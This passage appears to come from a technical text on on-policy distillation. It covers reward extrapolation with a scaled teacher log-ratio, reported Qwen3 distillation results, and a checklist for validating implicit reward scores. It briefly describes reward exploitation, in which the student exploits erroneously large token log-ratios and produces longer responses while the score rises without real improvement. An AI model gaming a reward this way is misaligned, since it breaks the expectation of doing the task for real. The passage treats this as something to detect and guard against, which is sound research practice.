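Direct-OPD belongs to a family of methods called on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores every token. The standard version minimises KL(π‖π_T), where π_T is the teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, rewrite this as a case of the KL-penalised objective. Adding and subtracting log π_ref gives

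−KL(π‖π_T) = E[ log(π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ] − KL(π‖π_ref)

The right-hand side is the usual objective with β = 1 and the teacher's log-ratio as the reward. Since π_ref cancels, this is true for any reference, even one that had no part in making the teacher. It is another instance of the rule that every policy is optimal for some reward.

The choice of reference starts to matter when the reward gets a different weight. Multiplying the log-ratio by λ changes the optimum to

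log π(y|x) = λ log π_T(y|x) + (1 − λ) log π_ref(y|x) − log Z(x)

*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives this for each token and shows that log Z drops out of the gradient. (Yang and colleagues omit log Z from their version, but the probabilities don't add up to one without it.) The policy is the same as in decoding-time realignment, but stored in a single model. The student's target lies between the reference and the teacher when λ is between 0 and 1, and beyond the teacher when λ is above 1. Yang and colleagues call the second case reward extrapolation.

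Yang and colleagues made teachers by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, one on mathematics and one on code. They then distilled each teacher into the original model. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

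A student can beat its only source of information, the teacher, by moving further in the direction the teacher has already moved, without learning anything new about which responses are good. In the running example, suppose the teacher is π* at β = 0.5. A student trained with λ = 1.25 aims for the optimum at β = 0.4, which raises the expected reward from 1.385 to about 1.60. If the teacher's training stopped early, training the student this way is similar to continuing the teacher's training, although 100 more steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%.

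Extrapolation also helped when the student was smaller than the teacher. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 23.1% on the mathematics tests at λ = 1 and 25.4% at λ = 1.25. The default reference here is the student's own starting model, so the log-ratio combines the effect of the teacher's training with every other difference between the two models. At λ = 1 the reference cancels, so these unrelated differences don't matter. Setting λ = 1.25 adds a quarter of the log-ratio, including those differences, to the teacher's log-probabilities. Using the teacher's model from before reinforcement learning as the reference removes them, and doing so consistently improved the results in a test with a 4-billion-parameter teacher.

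Extrapolation helps only within a narrow range of λ. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and performance could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student starts to exploit tokens whose log-ratios are mistakenly large. If an error gives one token a log-ratio of 5, λ = 1.25 multiplies the teacher's odds for that token by about 3.5, and λ = 1.5 multiplies them by about 12. Responses also kept getting longer as λ rose.

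*REOPD* (2026) makes the same criticism of uniform scaling and adds that λ has to be chosen separately for each training setting. One reason, according to *D^2-OPD*, is that the distance from the teacher depends on the size of the log-ratios as well as on λ, so a teacher that has barely moved from its reference needs a different λ from one that has moved a long way. A published λ is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the log-ratios, just as a published β is hard to interpret without the scale of the reward.

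As a shortcut, most implementations also adjust each token using only its own log-ratio and ignore that token's effect on later tokens. At λ = 1 this doesn't change the optimum, because a student that matches the teacher at every token also matches it on whole responses. At any other λ, training moves the student toward the token-by-token approximation from decoding-time realignment rather than the policy in the formula.

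### Validating a score before relying on it

The tests below take a few hundred labelled pairs and don't require the original training reward.

1. Decide what the score has to compare. Choosing among responses to one prompt needs only the right order. Comparing prompts needs a known reward for at least one response to each. Judging steps needs evidence about steps, and scaling the log-ratio needs the correct reference and penalty.
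2. Collect pairs from the place where the score will be used, such as the current model's own responses, and get labels from people, a checker or a separate model. With 500 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Held-out pairs from the training dataset are not a substitute, as the implicit reward trained on mathematics showed.
3. Compare the accuracy with that of simple alternatives on the same pairs: the length of the response, log π alone, log π_ref alone and, if possible, an explicit reward model trained on the same data. If length does as well as the log-ratio, the score may be measuring little else.
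4. Paraphrase both responses in each pair without changing their meaning, and score them again. A large fall in accuracy means that the score depends on wording. An accuracy well below 0.5 means that it would reward the wrong responses.
5. To use the score on individual steps, test it on solutions in which someone has marked the first error. Good best-of-N results don't establish that it can find errors.
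6. If a model will train on the score, or if λ will be above 1, increase the pressure gradually. At each stage, collect new responses and label them independently. Stop when the score keeps rising but the independent labels no longer improve, or when responses get longer without getting better.
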